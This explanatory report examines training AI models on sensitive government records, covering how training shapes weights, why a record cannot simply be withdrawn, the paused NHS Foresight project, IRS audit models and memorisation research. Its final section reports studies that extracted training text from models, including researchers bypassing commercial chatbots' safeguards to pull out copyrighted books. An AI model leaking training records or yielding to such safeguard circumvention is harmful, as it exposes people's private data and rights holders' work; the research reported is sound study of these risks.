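# Training AI models on sensitive government records: whether the data can be withdrawn and the withdrawal audited

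## What happens to a government record when a model is trained on it?

Administrative records are the data that public bodies collect to do their work, such as tax returns, benefit claims, school results and hospital episodes. Statisticians and social scientists have analysed these records for decades, and researchers and governments have more recently begun to train AI models on them. These models are programs that learn their behaviour from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. An agency that lends a researcher a table of records can ask for it back. Once a model has been trained on the table, it is much less clear what the agency, or a person whose record is in it, could ask for, or how anyone would check that the request had been met.

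The best-known AI models learned mostly from text on the web, where people mostly choose what they post. They have no such choice about administrative records such as tax files. Surveys miss people who decline to take part, but administrative data include everyone who comes into contact with public services, according to *What is administrative data?*, an explainer from ADR UK, which gives researchers access to such data. People who cannot refuse to hand over their data can object only afterwards.

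The records are also structured (mostly codes, dates and amounts, with little free prose), and agencies can link them across a person's lifetime. England's Longitudinal Education Outcomes dataset, which TASO's *Administrative Data Guide* lists as a source for research on higher education, links people's school and university records to their later employment, tax and benefits records. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Danish registers that share one personal identification number and hold up to 40 years of data on the entire population. Agencies normally de-identify records before research use by removing names and other direct identifiers. But linking records makes people easier to re-identify, because even when thousands share a diagnosis, very few also share a salary history and the same three changes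 of address.

### From record to weights

Mei Lin, an invented patient, is 57. In March a doctor diagnoses her with type 2 diabetes, a blood test shows very high sugar, and the doctor prescribes metformin. Five months later she goes to an emergency department with heart failure. Her national health insurer stores all of this as rows in a database.

A developer first turns the rows into a sequence. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for Comet, a family of models that the records company Epic and Microsoft trained on de-identified American hospital records. Comet uses a fixed vocabulary of 7,105 tokens, each standing for an event or part of one. A sequence starts with the patient's sex, race and age in a five-year band. Each diagnosis or drug becomes one to three tokens taken from its standard medical code. A laboratory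 result becomes two tokens, one for the test and one for where the value ranks among all results of that test, in tenths from lowest to highest. Other tokens mark the time between events. Mei Lin's year would become roughly this sequence: female, 55–59, clinic visit, diabetes, blood-sugar test, top tenth, metformin, end of visit, 3–6 months, emergency visit, heart failure.

The same method can also be applied to records outside medicine. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on encoded Danish labour and health registers covering about six million people. A salary payment became a short artificial sentence giving the income band, job type, industry and place.

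The model itself is a very long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given the sequence so far, the formula yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. When training begins the weights are random, so each of Comet's 7,105 tokens gets something like one chance in 7,105. The training program then compares the forecast with what happened to Mei Lin and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the forecast was. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, who trained partly on Taiwan's National Health Insurance records, write it as

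L = −(1/n) Σ log f(xⱼ | x₍₁₎ … x₍ⱼ₋₁₎)

Here f is the probability the model gave to xⱼ, the event that came next, and the formula averages over the n events in the sequence. If heart failure came next and the model had given it a 2% chance, that event contributes −log 0.02, or about 3.9. It would contribute about 0.7 at 50% and 0 at 100%.

Calculus then gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

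new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

After the step, the model might give heart failure a probability of 2.1% in the same circumstances, and that is all that happens to the record in one pass. Each step combines the errors from many patients' records. Comet's training averaged the error over 512 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, about four million predictions, before each adjustment. Mei Lin's year would supply about a dozen of those predictions. The largest Comet model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens drawn from a dataset of 151 billion, so it processed each record roughly a dozen times. Life2vec learned by filling in events that the program had hidden, but its training used the same kind of loss and small steps. So did the training of the Foresight model, which learned from English NHS records by predicting the next event.

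### Why there is no row to delete

Once training ends, the model runs without the records. Shmatko and colleagues trained a disease model, Delphi-2M, on 402,799 volunteers from the research cohort UK Biobank, then took the finished weights to Denmark and applied them to 1.9 million Danes without retraining. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million weights, between five and six for each person it was trained on, but none of them belongs to a single person. Every weight helps to produce forecasts for everyone, and each training step that included one person's record changed weights that other people's records also changed.

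Life2vec, a model trained on Danish records, illustrates what ends up in the weights. Its vocabulary had 100 tokens for levels of income, which started out as arbitrary labels. Savcisens and colleagues found that after training, the model had arranged all 100 in the right order. No single payslip contains that order. The model learned it from millions of payslips together, and would still have learned it if any one of them had been missing.

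Logging the training steps that Mei Lin's record caused and subtracting them would not produce the model that would have existed without her record. Each step starts from the weights that all earlier steps produced, so if her record had been absent from the first batch, every later adjustment for every other patient would have been slightly different. Subtracting her own steps leaves her record's effect on those later adjustments in place.

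Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can neatly locate one training example in a model's weights and erase it. A developer can instead remove the record from the training set, as from a database, and then train a new model.

The weights can still contain personal data, because models also memorise some training examples more or less exactly. A later section covers how often this happens. A model can hold a good deal of information about Mei Lin without storing it in any one place. Some developers have told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that models do not "store" personal data and that the law therefore does not apply to them. The ICO's *Debunking data protection myths about AI* rejects this because some models can contain the data they learned from.

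### Four uses that public debate runs together

When a government announces that it will "use AI on" its records, it may mean any of four things, some far easier to undo than others.

**Retrieval** does not change the model's weights. When an official asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the agency's files and copies them into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this the default when an organisation wants answers about documents that the vendor did not train on. Mei Lin's record is still a row in a database. Deleting it requires removing the row, its entry in the search index, and any saved conversations that quote it.

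Much of the public argument is about systems that may never be trained on the records they handle. In February 2026 the Massachusetts governor's office, in *Governor Healey Announces Massachusetts to Become First State to Deploy ChatGPT* (2026), promised that an assistant for nearly 40,000 state employees would protect state data. Eight months later, *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) reported that advocates had concerns. For withdrawal, the main question about any such assistant is whether the vendor trains on what staff enter. If it doesn't, the residents' data sit in files and logs that somebody can erase.

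**A small predictive model** does one job, such as scoring benefit claims for fraud. Waxler and colleagues built models of this type to compare with Comet. They reduced each patient's history to a count of how often each code appeared, and fitted logistic regressions and decision trees to as many as five million histories per task. A logistic regression has one weight per code, so Mei Lin's diabetes survives only as a minute contribution to the diabetes weight. To remove it, the agency drops the record and fits the model again, which is cheap by the standards of AI. (It may also be all that the agency needs: the trees generally did better than a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, trained for the same single task.)

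A few small models store real people's records. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* gives the example of support vector machines, which keep a handful of their training examples to classify new cases. A developer can look those examples up, but erasing one may still require retraining or deleting the model. Retraining also doesn't remove a fraud score the model has already produced, which usually goes into the claimant's own file.

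**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. It suits agencies with too little data to train a model of their own. *LifeSentence* (2026) applied a language model to the life histories of about 65,000 people, and notes that training from scratch, as life2vec did, takes very large datasets. In ordinary fine-tuning, the records change the model's existing weights. In low-rank adaptation, which needs less computation, the developer freezes those weights and trains a small add-on with a hundredth or a thousandth as many. If the records were used only to train the add-on, deleting it removes the influence of the whole fine-tuning dataset. Removing only Mei Lin's influence requires retraining the add-on without her records.

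Discarding the fine-tuned stage removes a record's influence only if the record was not also used in the first stage. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes a hospital simulator trained first on all its records from 2011 to 2022 and then fine-tuned on those from 2022. If the fine-tuned stage were discarded, the base model would still have been trained on the 2022 patients. Sun and colleagues used 80% of their patients for the first stage and kept the other 20% for fine-tuning and testing, with no overlap, so the base model was not trained on anyone in the smaller group.

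**Training from scratch** starts from random weights, so everything the model learns comes from the records. Comet, life2vec and the Taiwanese–American models were all trained this way. There is no earlier trained version without the records to go back to, so removing one record's influence means repeating the whole run without it. Sun and colleagues estimate that a run for their one-billion-weight model takes about 1,280 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. A health ministry could do that occasionally, but hardly after every patient's request to withdraw.

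### What withdrawal can mean

Suppose Mei Lin asks her insurer to withdraw her record. She could mean three things. Withdrawing the stored data means that the insurer and the developer delete the copy of her record that they prepared for training. (The original normally stays, because the insurer still has to pay for her metformin.) Withdrawing the record's influence means that the developer replaces the model with one that her record did not influence. Withdrawing the model from use means that everyone stops running it.

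Deleting the training records, switching off the model, and erasing its weights and derivatives are separate steps, and doing one does not do the others. The ICO's guidance says that erasing someone's data from a training set does not oblige an organisation to erase every model trained on it, unless the model contains the data or lets someone infer it. A developer can therefore delete the records and keep the model in service. A ministry can also switch a model off while its weights stay on a disk, or while derivatives such as fine-tuned copies stay in use elsewhere. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second Delphi model entirely on artificial patients generated by the first, and it performed nearly as well.

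Developers sometimes block a model from producing certain outputs and call this withdrawal, but the record's influence stays in the model's weights. *SoK* (2025), a review of such techniques for language models, calls this suppression and presents it as the pragmatic alternative when true removal isn't feasible.

Even if Mei Lin's record is completely removed, a model may still make predictions about her. Bogen and colleagues point out that taking data out of training gives no guarantee about what the new model will produce. If a retrained model is given her diabetes diagnosis and blood test, it may well forecast heart failure, because it learned the same pattern from thousands of other patients. If she wants nobody to make that forecast about her, she needs a rule about how models are used.

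A request from one person also differs from the recall of a whole dataset, such as when a court finds that an agency had no power to share it. With one person, the hard part is often finding the record, since the developer may hold no names. The ICO says the person can supply details, such as a list of recent purchases, that identify the matching entry. Removing that entry will make no visible difference to the model, which removes one excuse for refusing but also makes it hard to check whether the developer complied. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring a developer to scrap an entire model over one person's request would be an extreme reading of European erasure law. They suggest that developers could collect requests and retrain periodically.

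If an agency recalls all its data, nobody has to search for individuals' records, but the model may change drastically. If Taiwan recalled its data, Sun and colleagues would lose the records of more than three million patients and still have those of two million Americans to train on. A model trained only on one agency's records would have no training data left.

### Who is involved

Any withdrawal involves four parties. The person the record describes usually knows the least. Sun and colleagues obtained their Taiwanese data through a medical school, de-identified and under an exemption from ethics review, so a patient in Taipei would have had little reason to suspect that their record was used. The record-holding agency is the public body legally responsible for the records. It knows what it handed over but may never have handled the weights. The developer, which may be a company, a university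 or the agency's own staff, trains the model and has the training files, the weights and the logs. Hiring a developer does not relieve the agency of its duties. If the agency decides how the data will be used and the developer works on its behalf, the ICO says their contract must require the developer to help with people's requests.

The auditor has to establish whether a withdrawal took place without having witnessed it. The auditor might be a regulator, a court's expert or a firm that the agency pays, and what it can learn depends on what the other parties let it see. The ICO says that its audits and investigations can involve interviews, on-site tests and remote checks, and that its staff sometimes recover and examine AI systems. An outside researcher may only be able to type questions into the finished model.

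## Which sensitive records have been used or proposed for training?

Developers have already trained models on English health records, American tax returns and Danish registers of health, work and pay. Training on classified military files and national collections of public data is still mostly at the planning stage. The best documented case is Foresight, which was trained on English NHS records. NHS England, which holds the records, halted the project after researchers had trained the model, so the case also shows how much remains after a project is halted.

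### Foresight

Researchers at King's College London and University College London (UCL) trained the first Foresight model on hospital notes. *Foresight* (2022) lists three sources: free text from King's College Hospital going back to 1999, the South London and Maudsley trust's notes on people with serious mental illness, and a public American intensive care dataset. Software picked out the medical terms, and the model learned which terms tended to follow others.

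In 2023 the project expanded to all of England, using NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a controlled computing platform where approved researchers analyse records that may not leave it. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered about 57 million people and over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, sorted into more than 40,000 types. The records included vaccinations, GP visits, hospital admissions and emergency attendances, according to pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power. NHS England says that neither company could see the data or the model, and that the trained model must also stay in the environment.

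Press reports, including one from ZME Science, describe this version as based on Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The team used Llama's architecture but none of Meta's trained weights. Ellershaw's project slides, *Foresight*, specify a model with 243 million weights that started out random, which means it was trained from scratch. The training would take little computing to repeat, as it ran for four days on eight A10 graphics processors, or 768 processor-hours.

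Sources disagree on how many people were in the training data. Ellershaw's slides give 57 million people and about 8 billion events. A poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million people and 13 billion events. A preprint that the team published in August 2026 gives 55 million people. The largest figure is roughly the population of England and probably counts everyone with records in the environment. The smaller figures may leave out unusable records or patients set aside for testing. The team must also have changed which events it counted, because the smallest number of people comes with the largest number of events. The preprint also mentions several trained versions, which may not all have used the same patients. A patient who wants to withdraw could be one of the six million people included in the largest figure but not the smallest, and only a list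 of the records used in each training run would show whether theirs were among them.

### A Covid dataset and a general-purpose model

During the pandemic, the government ordered GP practices to supply the coded history of every patient who had not opted out. NHS England guidance confirms that the original order covers Covid-19 purposes only. The Foresight team got access to these records through a research consortium on heart disease and Covid, run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which is part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK).

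medConfidential (2025), a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, set out what it thought had gone wrong in a complaint to the ICO that July. HDR UK's own board had approved Foresight as one more project under an umbrella agreement from 2020. The complaint found no sign in published minutes that NHS England's independent data advisers, or the doctors' panel that is supposed to review uses of GP data, had ever considered it. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) speaks of "rigorous approval processes" in which members of the public took part. Both accounts can be true, since the processes that King's describes were those of HDR UK's centre.

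Descriptions of Foresight differ in how closely they tie it to Covid research. Ellershaw's slides describe an evaluation that fits the label fairly well, forecasting the risk of about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after a Covid infection and over the year 2023. The launch publicity in May 2025 covered heart attacks, new diagnoses, health inequalities and NHS planning. medConfidential complains that the publicity barely mentioned the Covid limit. The King's announcement does state the limit, in a passage about the researchers' hopes of widening the model's scope.

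A purpose limit is easier to apply to a table than to a model. If a researcher asks for a table to study strokes after Covid, the agency can check that the analysis is about that. A model trained to predict every next event can forecast any event in its vocabulary, whatever the reason for building it, so limiting it to Covid means controlling every later query.

On 29 May 2025 the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed NHS England, recommending that the agency refer itself to the ICO and pause the project in the meantime. David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs, who supplied the records, had not known that data collected for Covid research was training an AI model, as Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in a statement from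 the RCGP (2025) that GPs are data controllers, legally responsible for their patients' records, and wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. It said patient privacy was central to the project and that it had met the committee to explain the controls. According to medConfidential, minutes from 5 June show that the agency also closed the approval route that Foresight had used. A week later its advisers looked at the other projects waiting in that route, all of which HDR UK had already approved, and declined to support most of them.

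The pause cut off the researchers' access but did nothing to the weights.

### Personal data, opt-outs and memorisation

If the records are not personal data, data protection law gives patients no right to object to their use or to have them erased. Patients' rights therefore depended on whether "de-identified" meant that the data was no longer personal. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, called the data "anonymised" in the launch announcement. medConfidential says that NHS England also treated the processing as involving no personal data.

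Its complaint explains why that is hard to defend. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a pseudonym but left the other fields unchanged. If a woman has given birth three times, for example, the combination of dates is almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knows those dates can find her pseudonym, which links to every other diagnosis she has had. Under the ICO's guidance, pseudonymised data is still personal data. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the ICO, HDR UK and the researchers all accepted this by 2026. This is an opponent's account of the other side's position, but it is consistent with the guidance.

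Independent scientists were also cautious. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model* that protecting patients' privacy in powerful generative health models is an "open, unsolved scientific problem". The detail that makes the data useful also makes it hard to anonymise. Rocher wanted such models to remain under strict NHS control but did not want the work stopped.

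Patients in England can opt out in two ways, but someone who had used both would still have had their hospital admissions in Foresight's training data. One opt-out stops a GP practice from sharing the patient's record for purposes other than care. ZME Science, drawing on *New Scientist*, reported that the project honoured this opt-out but that it did not cover hospital, vaccination or registry data. The other, the national data opt-out, is meant to cover research and planning across the health service. NHS England did not apply it, because uses for the pandemic are exempt. medConfidential accepts that exemption for real pandemic work but argues that it does not apply if Foresight was something else. Opting out now would keep a patient's GP record out of later collections but would not change the trained model.

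Chris Tomlinson, the UCL researcher who co-led the project, told *New Scientist* around the launch that the team had not yet tested whether the model could reveal records from its training data. The planned tests listed in Ellershaw's slides, which cover accuracy, calibration, and results by age, sex and ethnicity, would not detect memorisation.

NHS England's best answer to these concerns is that the model is kept inside the environment. While it stays there, anything it has memorised can reach only approved researchers, who can already see de-identified records there. I find no fault with that argument for a pilot, but it gets weaker as the project succeeds, because a forecast helps a patient only when a doctor or planner outside the environment can use it.

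### What followed the pause

Little about the ICO's inquiry into Foresight is public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, part of which the ICO withheld. The fullest account of the findings is in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a long attack on HDR UK's leadership. It says the ICO concluded that NHS England was the controller and HDR UK was not, and accepted that Foresight was a Covid project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was. This account is hard to check because medConfidential is a party to the dispute and the investigation report does not seem to be public.

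In the passage medConfidential quotes from the August 2026 preprint, the researchers write that by the time of the pause they had trained several versions of Foresight, including one on the full training dataset. They had also generated forecasts of Covid outcomes and computed summary scores, but had not yet asked to export any of those scores, a step that requires a disclosure check. No checked result had therefore left the environment when two cabinet ministers praised the project. medConfidential takes this as proof that the publicity was empty. That goes a little far, since most of the launch material says what the model "could" do, and the earlier hospital version had published results. NHS England's case study is harder to defend because it says that Foresight "demonstrates" significant potential benefits.

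The rules on the GP data have since changed. *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (NHS England, 2026), a legal instruction from the health secretary, requires NHS England to set up a service that shares the pandemic GP collection with approved studies for research beyond Covid. Gray (2026) gives the conditions in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, a paper for NHS England's board. The duty took effect on 10 February 2026. A study may receive only its own participants' records, and those participants must have given explicit consent unless they lack capacity and mental capacity law permits the research. Outside researchers may use the data only through a secure data environment. Three studies were seeking approval in March: UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England.

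Doctors' representatives had warned that repurposing the data without asking patients could damage trust, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). medConfidential (2026) says that ministers can now reuse every patient's GP data however they like, but the consent condition contradicts that. The group's stronger point is that the government told patients the collection was for Covid, then changed the purpose once it had the data. HDR UK (2026) replies that these participants agreed to research long ago, and that GP records hold the earliest signs of disease.

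The Direction does not authorise another model like Foresight, because most of the 57 million people whose records Foresight used never joined any of the three studies. Data shared under the Direction could well be used to train models like Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from UK Biobank volunteers. Foresight remains paused, and medConfidential says nobody has submitted it for approval through the normal route.

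Like Foresight, the generative model that Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues present in *SurvivEHR* was trained on British GP records, in this case 7.6 billion coded events from 23 million patients.

### Tax returns

Tax agencies used predictive models well before chatbots existed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reports 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The two oldest date from 2008, and the established uses include choosing which returns to examine.

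A model of this kind learns from examinations that have already taken place. Each past return becomes a row of figures, such as income, deductions and type of business, and the row ends with what the examiner found: extra tax due, or nothing. In a simple version, a logistic regression, the training program looks for weights that make the following probability match those outcomes as closely as possible:

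p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a figure from the return, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training gives b = −2, a weight of 3 on deductions as a share of income, and a weight of 1 on running a cash business. A café owner who deducts 60% of her income gets s = 0.8 and a probability of 69%. An employee who deducts 20% gets s = −1.4 and a probability of 20%. The agency examines the café owner's return first, and can add the result to the training data the next time it fits the model.

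Only audited returns have a known outcome, so a model trained on audit results learns mostly from taxpayers the agency has already investigated. It scores other taxpayers' returns but doesn't train on them. This skews the model, since it learns most about the kinds of taxpayer that examiners already suspected. The IRS partly corrects for this by auditing some returns at random. Other methods learn what an ordinary return looks like and flag unusual ones. They don't need audit results, so every return in the training set contributes.

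The number of IRS models trained on taxpayers' records is much harder to determine. GAO found that 65 of the 126 uses were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. One use can involve several models and datasets, so 126 is not a count of models. Some uses are commercial tools, such as meeting summaries in Microsoft Teams, that need no training on tax data. Another complication is that 77 uses were still in development.

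The IRS's own AI inventory has gaps too. GAO learned that it left out AI tools the agency had contracted for use in building criminal cases. A project to detect insider threats began in November 2022 but was not listed until June 2025. Government-wide rules required agencies to list every regression model in 2023 but dropped the requirement in 2024, so a model like the one above could influence who is audited without appearing in the inventory. The IRS research unit also told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. Those employees are among the people who would know which returns were used in which model. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including better checks on the inventory.

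### Registers, classified files and national libraries

Denmark's life2vec covered more of people's lives than Foresight did, combining health records with records of jobs and pay. The registers cover six million people, but the training data may have included fewer. *TEDDY* (2026), which compares earlier models of this type, puts the number at 2.3 million adults and the model's size at 8.4 million weights. The life2vec project was completed academic research on personal records, and Danish law lets researchers use the registers without asking each resident.

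Press reports in March 2026 said that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data. Most of this material is not administrative records, but intelligence files do name people, who can hardly ask to withdraw from a file they don't know exists. Training also makes access harder to control than retrieval does. A search system can check a user's clearance before it opens each document, but once a model has been trained on many documents, the clearance has to apply to the whole model.

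Three national schemes often come up in the same discussions, and they differ a good deal in how much they involve personal records:

- The UK's Health Data Research Service, which is still being set up, will handle patients' records. King's College London says that its design should make projects like Foresight "much easier to support". Training on personal records is therefore part of the plan.
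- The UK's National Data Library is meant to make public-sector data easier to find, link and reuse. The government's AI action plan of January 2025 called for opening at least five public datasets to AI researchers and innovators. Such datasets might hold weather readings or benefit claims, so the name alone doesn't settle whether personal records are involved.
- The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, does set out to train models on federal data. Its target is scientific data, such as that held by the national laboratories, rather than tax or benefit files.

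The European Health Data Space will open health records to researchers across the EU under its own legal rules. In the United States, critics fear that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, could train AI models on the federal databases it can access.

### The case for training on these records, and the case against

The researchers' main argument is that the training data needs broad coverage. Tomlinson says that a model meant to benefit all patients must be trained on records of all their conditions, and that research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases. For example, a disease that affects one person in 100,000 would have about 570 patients in all of England. It would have only about 15 among the 1.5 million patients that Ellershaw's slides give for the first Foresight, which is too few to learn much from.

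Vin Diwakar, NHS England's national director of transformation, argues in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that a well-tested model could help prevent illness by directing early treatment to the people who would benefit. Wahbi El-Bouri of the University of Liverpool thinks using NHS data is vital but doubts the case for prevention. People mostly enter NHS records when something is already wrong, so the model learns little from those who stay healthy. El-Bouri adds that the data is often incomplete or wrong. Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology points out that better prediction does not by itself make anyone healthier. Only trials in real care can show whether a model improves health, and Foresight never reached that stage.

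The justification for fraud detection is different, because a tax agency has to check returns whether or not it uses AI, and a model that selects them well means fewer honest people are examined. Fraud detection also could not be voluntary, since the people with most to hide would withdraw first. This is a strong reason to refuse individual withdrawals, but it does not justify hiding which records trained the model, or keeping it in use if it turns out to single out people unfairly.

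Supporters also argue that the public should own what is built from its records. Epic and Microsoft have Comet, a model trained on American hospital records, and public bodies that train no models themselves may end up renting similar ones from companies. One of the Foresight team's stated aims was to show that the NHS could train such models on its own national data, and the team gave its commercial partners no access to the records or the weights. Bannister thinks companies will be needed to turn any such model into a product, so somebody still has to decide the terms of their access.

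The doctors' objection is about trust. Hawthorne warned that whatever AI achieves will be undermined if patients stop trusting the NHS with their data. Patients who feel deceived can opt out or tell their GP less, and the dataset then loses the completeness that justified using it. An earlier national scheme to collect GP data collapsed within weeks of its launch in 2021, according to medConfidential.

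medConfidential would let researchers build and test models inside the secure environment and take out only what they learn. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which found that the steroid dexamethasone helped some patients with Covid. Doctors everywhere could act on that finding, and nobody had to hand them a multi-gigabyte file that might contain patients' records. This works well for a treatment effect that fits in a sentence. It works less well for a forecast that draws on hundreds of details of one patient's history, because there the model is the result. In that case the NHS would have to run the model inside the environment for good, or show that its weights are safe to release.

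The conflict is greatest for rare diseases. One of 570 patients with a rare disease adds far more to the model than one of several million people with diabetes. Because the disease is rare, that patient's record is also easier to pick out, and the model gets worse if the patient withdraws.

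## Can people's records be extracted from a trained model?

Researchers have extracted almost all of a novel from a commercial chatbot, and thousands of names, dates and places from a language model fine-tuned on hospital notes. Similar attempts on models trained on coded health records, which are the most similar to Foresight, have recovered very little about any individual. Much of the difference comes from how often a text appears in the training data and how large the model is relative to the number of people in the data.

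### Why models memorise rare cases

A model is most likely to memorise the records of patients with rare diseases, and withdrawing those records would also harm its performance most. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why such records are memorised. On Feldman's definition, a training method memorises the outcome attached to a record if the resulting model predicts that outcome but a model trained without the record probably would not.

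Datasets about people usually contain a few very common types of case and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose a million patients include 50,000 who are each the only example of their type, and each of these types also appears about once in the next million patients. A model that ignored those 50,000 would have no relevant examples for about 5% of the new patients. It can't learn a general pattern from a single example, so it can only do well on those new patients by storing what happened to the earlier patient of the same type. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later theorem with the same conclusion for one-off cases, but adds that the theory may not apply to more typical datasets.

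Tax returns have a long tail of rare cases too. An examiner might find undeclared income on the return of a taxpayer who lives on a canal boat, breeds racehorses and earns royalties from a hymn book. No other return would look like this one, so the most direct way for training to lower the loss would be to link that combination of entries to that finding. If a clerk had added a zero to the royalties by mistake, training would link the wrong figure to the finding too, because nothing in the data would mark it as an error. According to a 2023 review of memorisation research, also titled *SoK*, training can't separate useful rare cases from mislabelled ones, so the model probably memorises both.

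Feldman's argument concerns only the outcome, which is much less than the whole record. A fraud model that has memorised the finding on the hymn-book return outputs only a score, so nobody can make it print the return. A generative model such as Foresight or Comet treats every event in a history as an outcome to predict, so it could in principle reproduce part of someone's record.

### How much a model can store

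Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small language models can store by training them on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits they needed to encode the strings with the trained model's help. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, however much data they added.

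Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the limit at about 0.8 bits per weight, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per weight for one small fine-tuning add-on.

Even at 3.6 bits per weight, Foresight's 243 million weights could hold only about 15 bits for each of 57 million people, which is roughly enough to identify one event from 40,000 types. On average, then, Foresight could store one unpredictable event per person, out of roughly 175 in each record.

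Models don't divide the space equally among their training texts, though. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on mostly English web text, the passages it memorised most were those with the rarest words. It could reproduce one of them, a string of Japanese, in full from a single token, even though the researchers had removed all duplicates from the data. A model can therefore memorise a text that appears only once, if the text is unusual enough.

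### Extraction from language models

Researchers usually test for extraction by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names and contact details. In 2023 they showed that larger models memorise more, and that extraction is more likely when text is repeated in the data or the prompt is longer. That same year, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT despite its safeguards. The longest passage they extracted was just over 4,000 characters.

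Those tests mostly gave a yes or a no. But language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and it is more useful to know how often the model reproduces the original text. Probabilistic extraction measures this, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied it to whole books. The probability q of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, q is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if q was at least 0.1%.

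If one query yields a record with probability q, then n independent queries yield it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each query has a 0.001 chance of producing the true record (q = 0.001), the chance that at least one does is about 63% after 1,000 queries and 95% after 3,000. A limit of 100 queries per user would reduce this to about 10%, but ten users who pooled their queries would have a 63% chance. An attacker also has to recognise the right answer. After 1,000 queries about Mei Lin, they might have one true continuation of her record and 999 plausible false ones.

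A model can memorise little of its training data on average and still reproduce particular items almost in full. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 200 books from a collection of nearly 200,000. They prompted each model with 50 tokens from a book, measured how likely it was to produce the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole collection. Yet it could reproduce passages covering about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, and from a six-token prompt it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta, the passages it could reproduce covered under 0.4% of the book.

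The same experiments show how much each of Carlini's factors matters:

- **Model size:** The version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights memorised far less than the one with 70 billion.
- **Length of prompt:** For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised the share that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce from about 12% to nearly 80%.
- **Repetition:** Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only widely quoted lines from one test book, such as passages from the King James Bible.

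How much text can be extracted from a model also depends on how it was trained. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce 4% and 6%.

To check whether their results could be coincidence, the researchers ran Llama on books published after its training. In the book they describe most fully, no passage had a q anywhere near the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

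Companies add safeguards to the models they sell, with mixed results. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. After the researchers bypassed the safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% without the researchers bypassing any safeguards. Most attempts on the other books recovered 10% or less.

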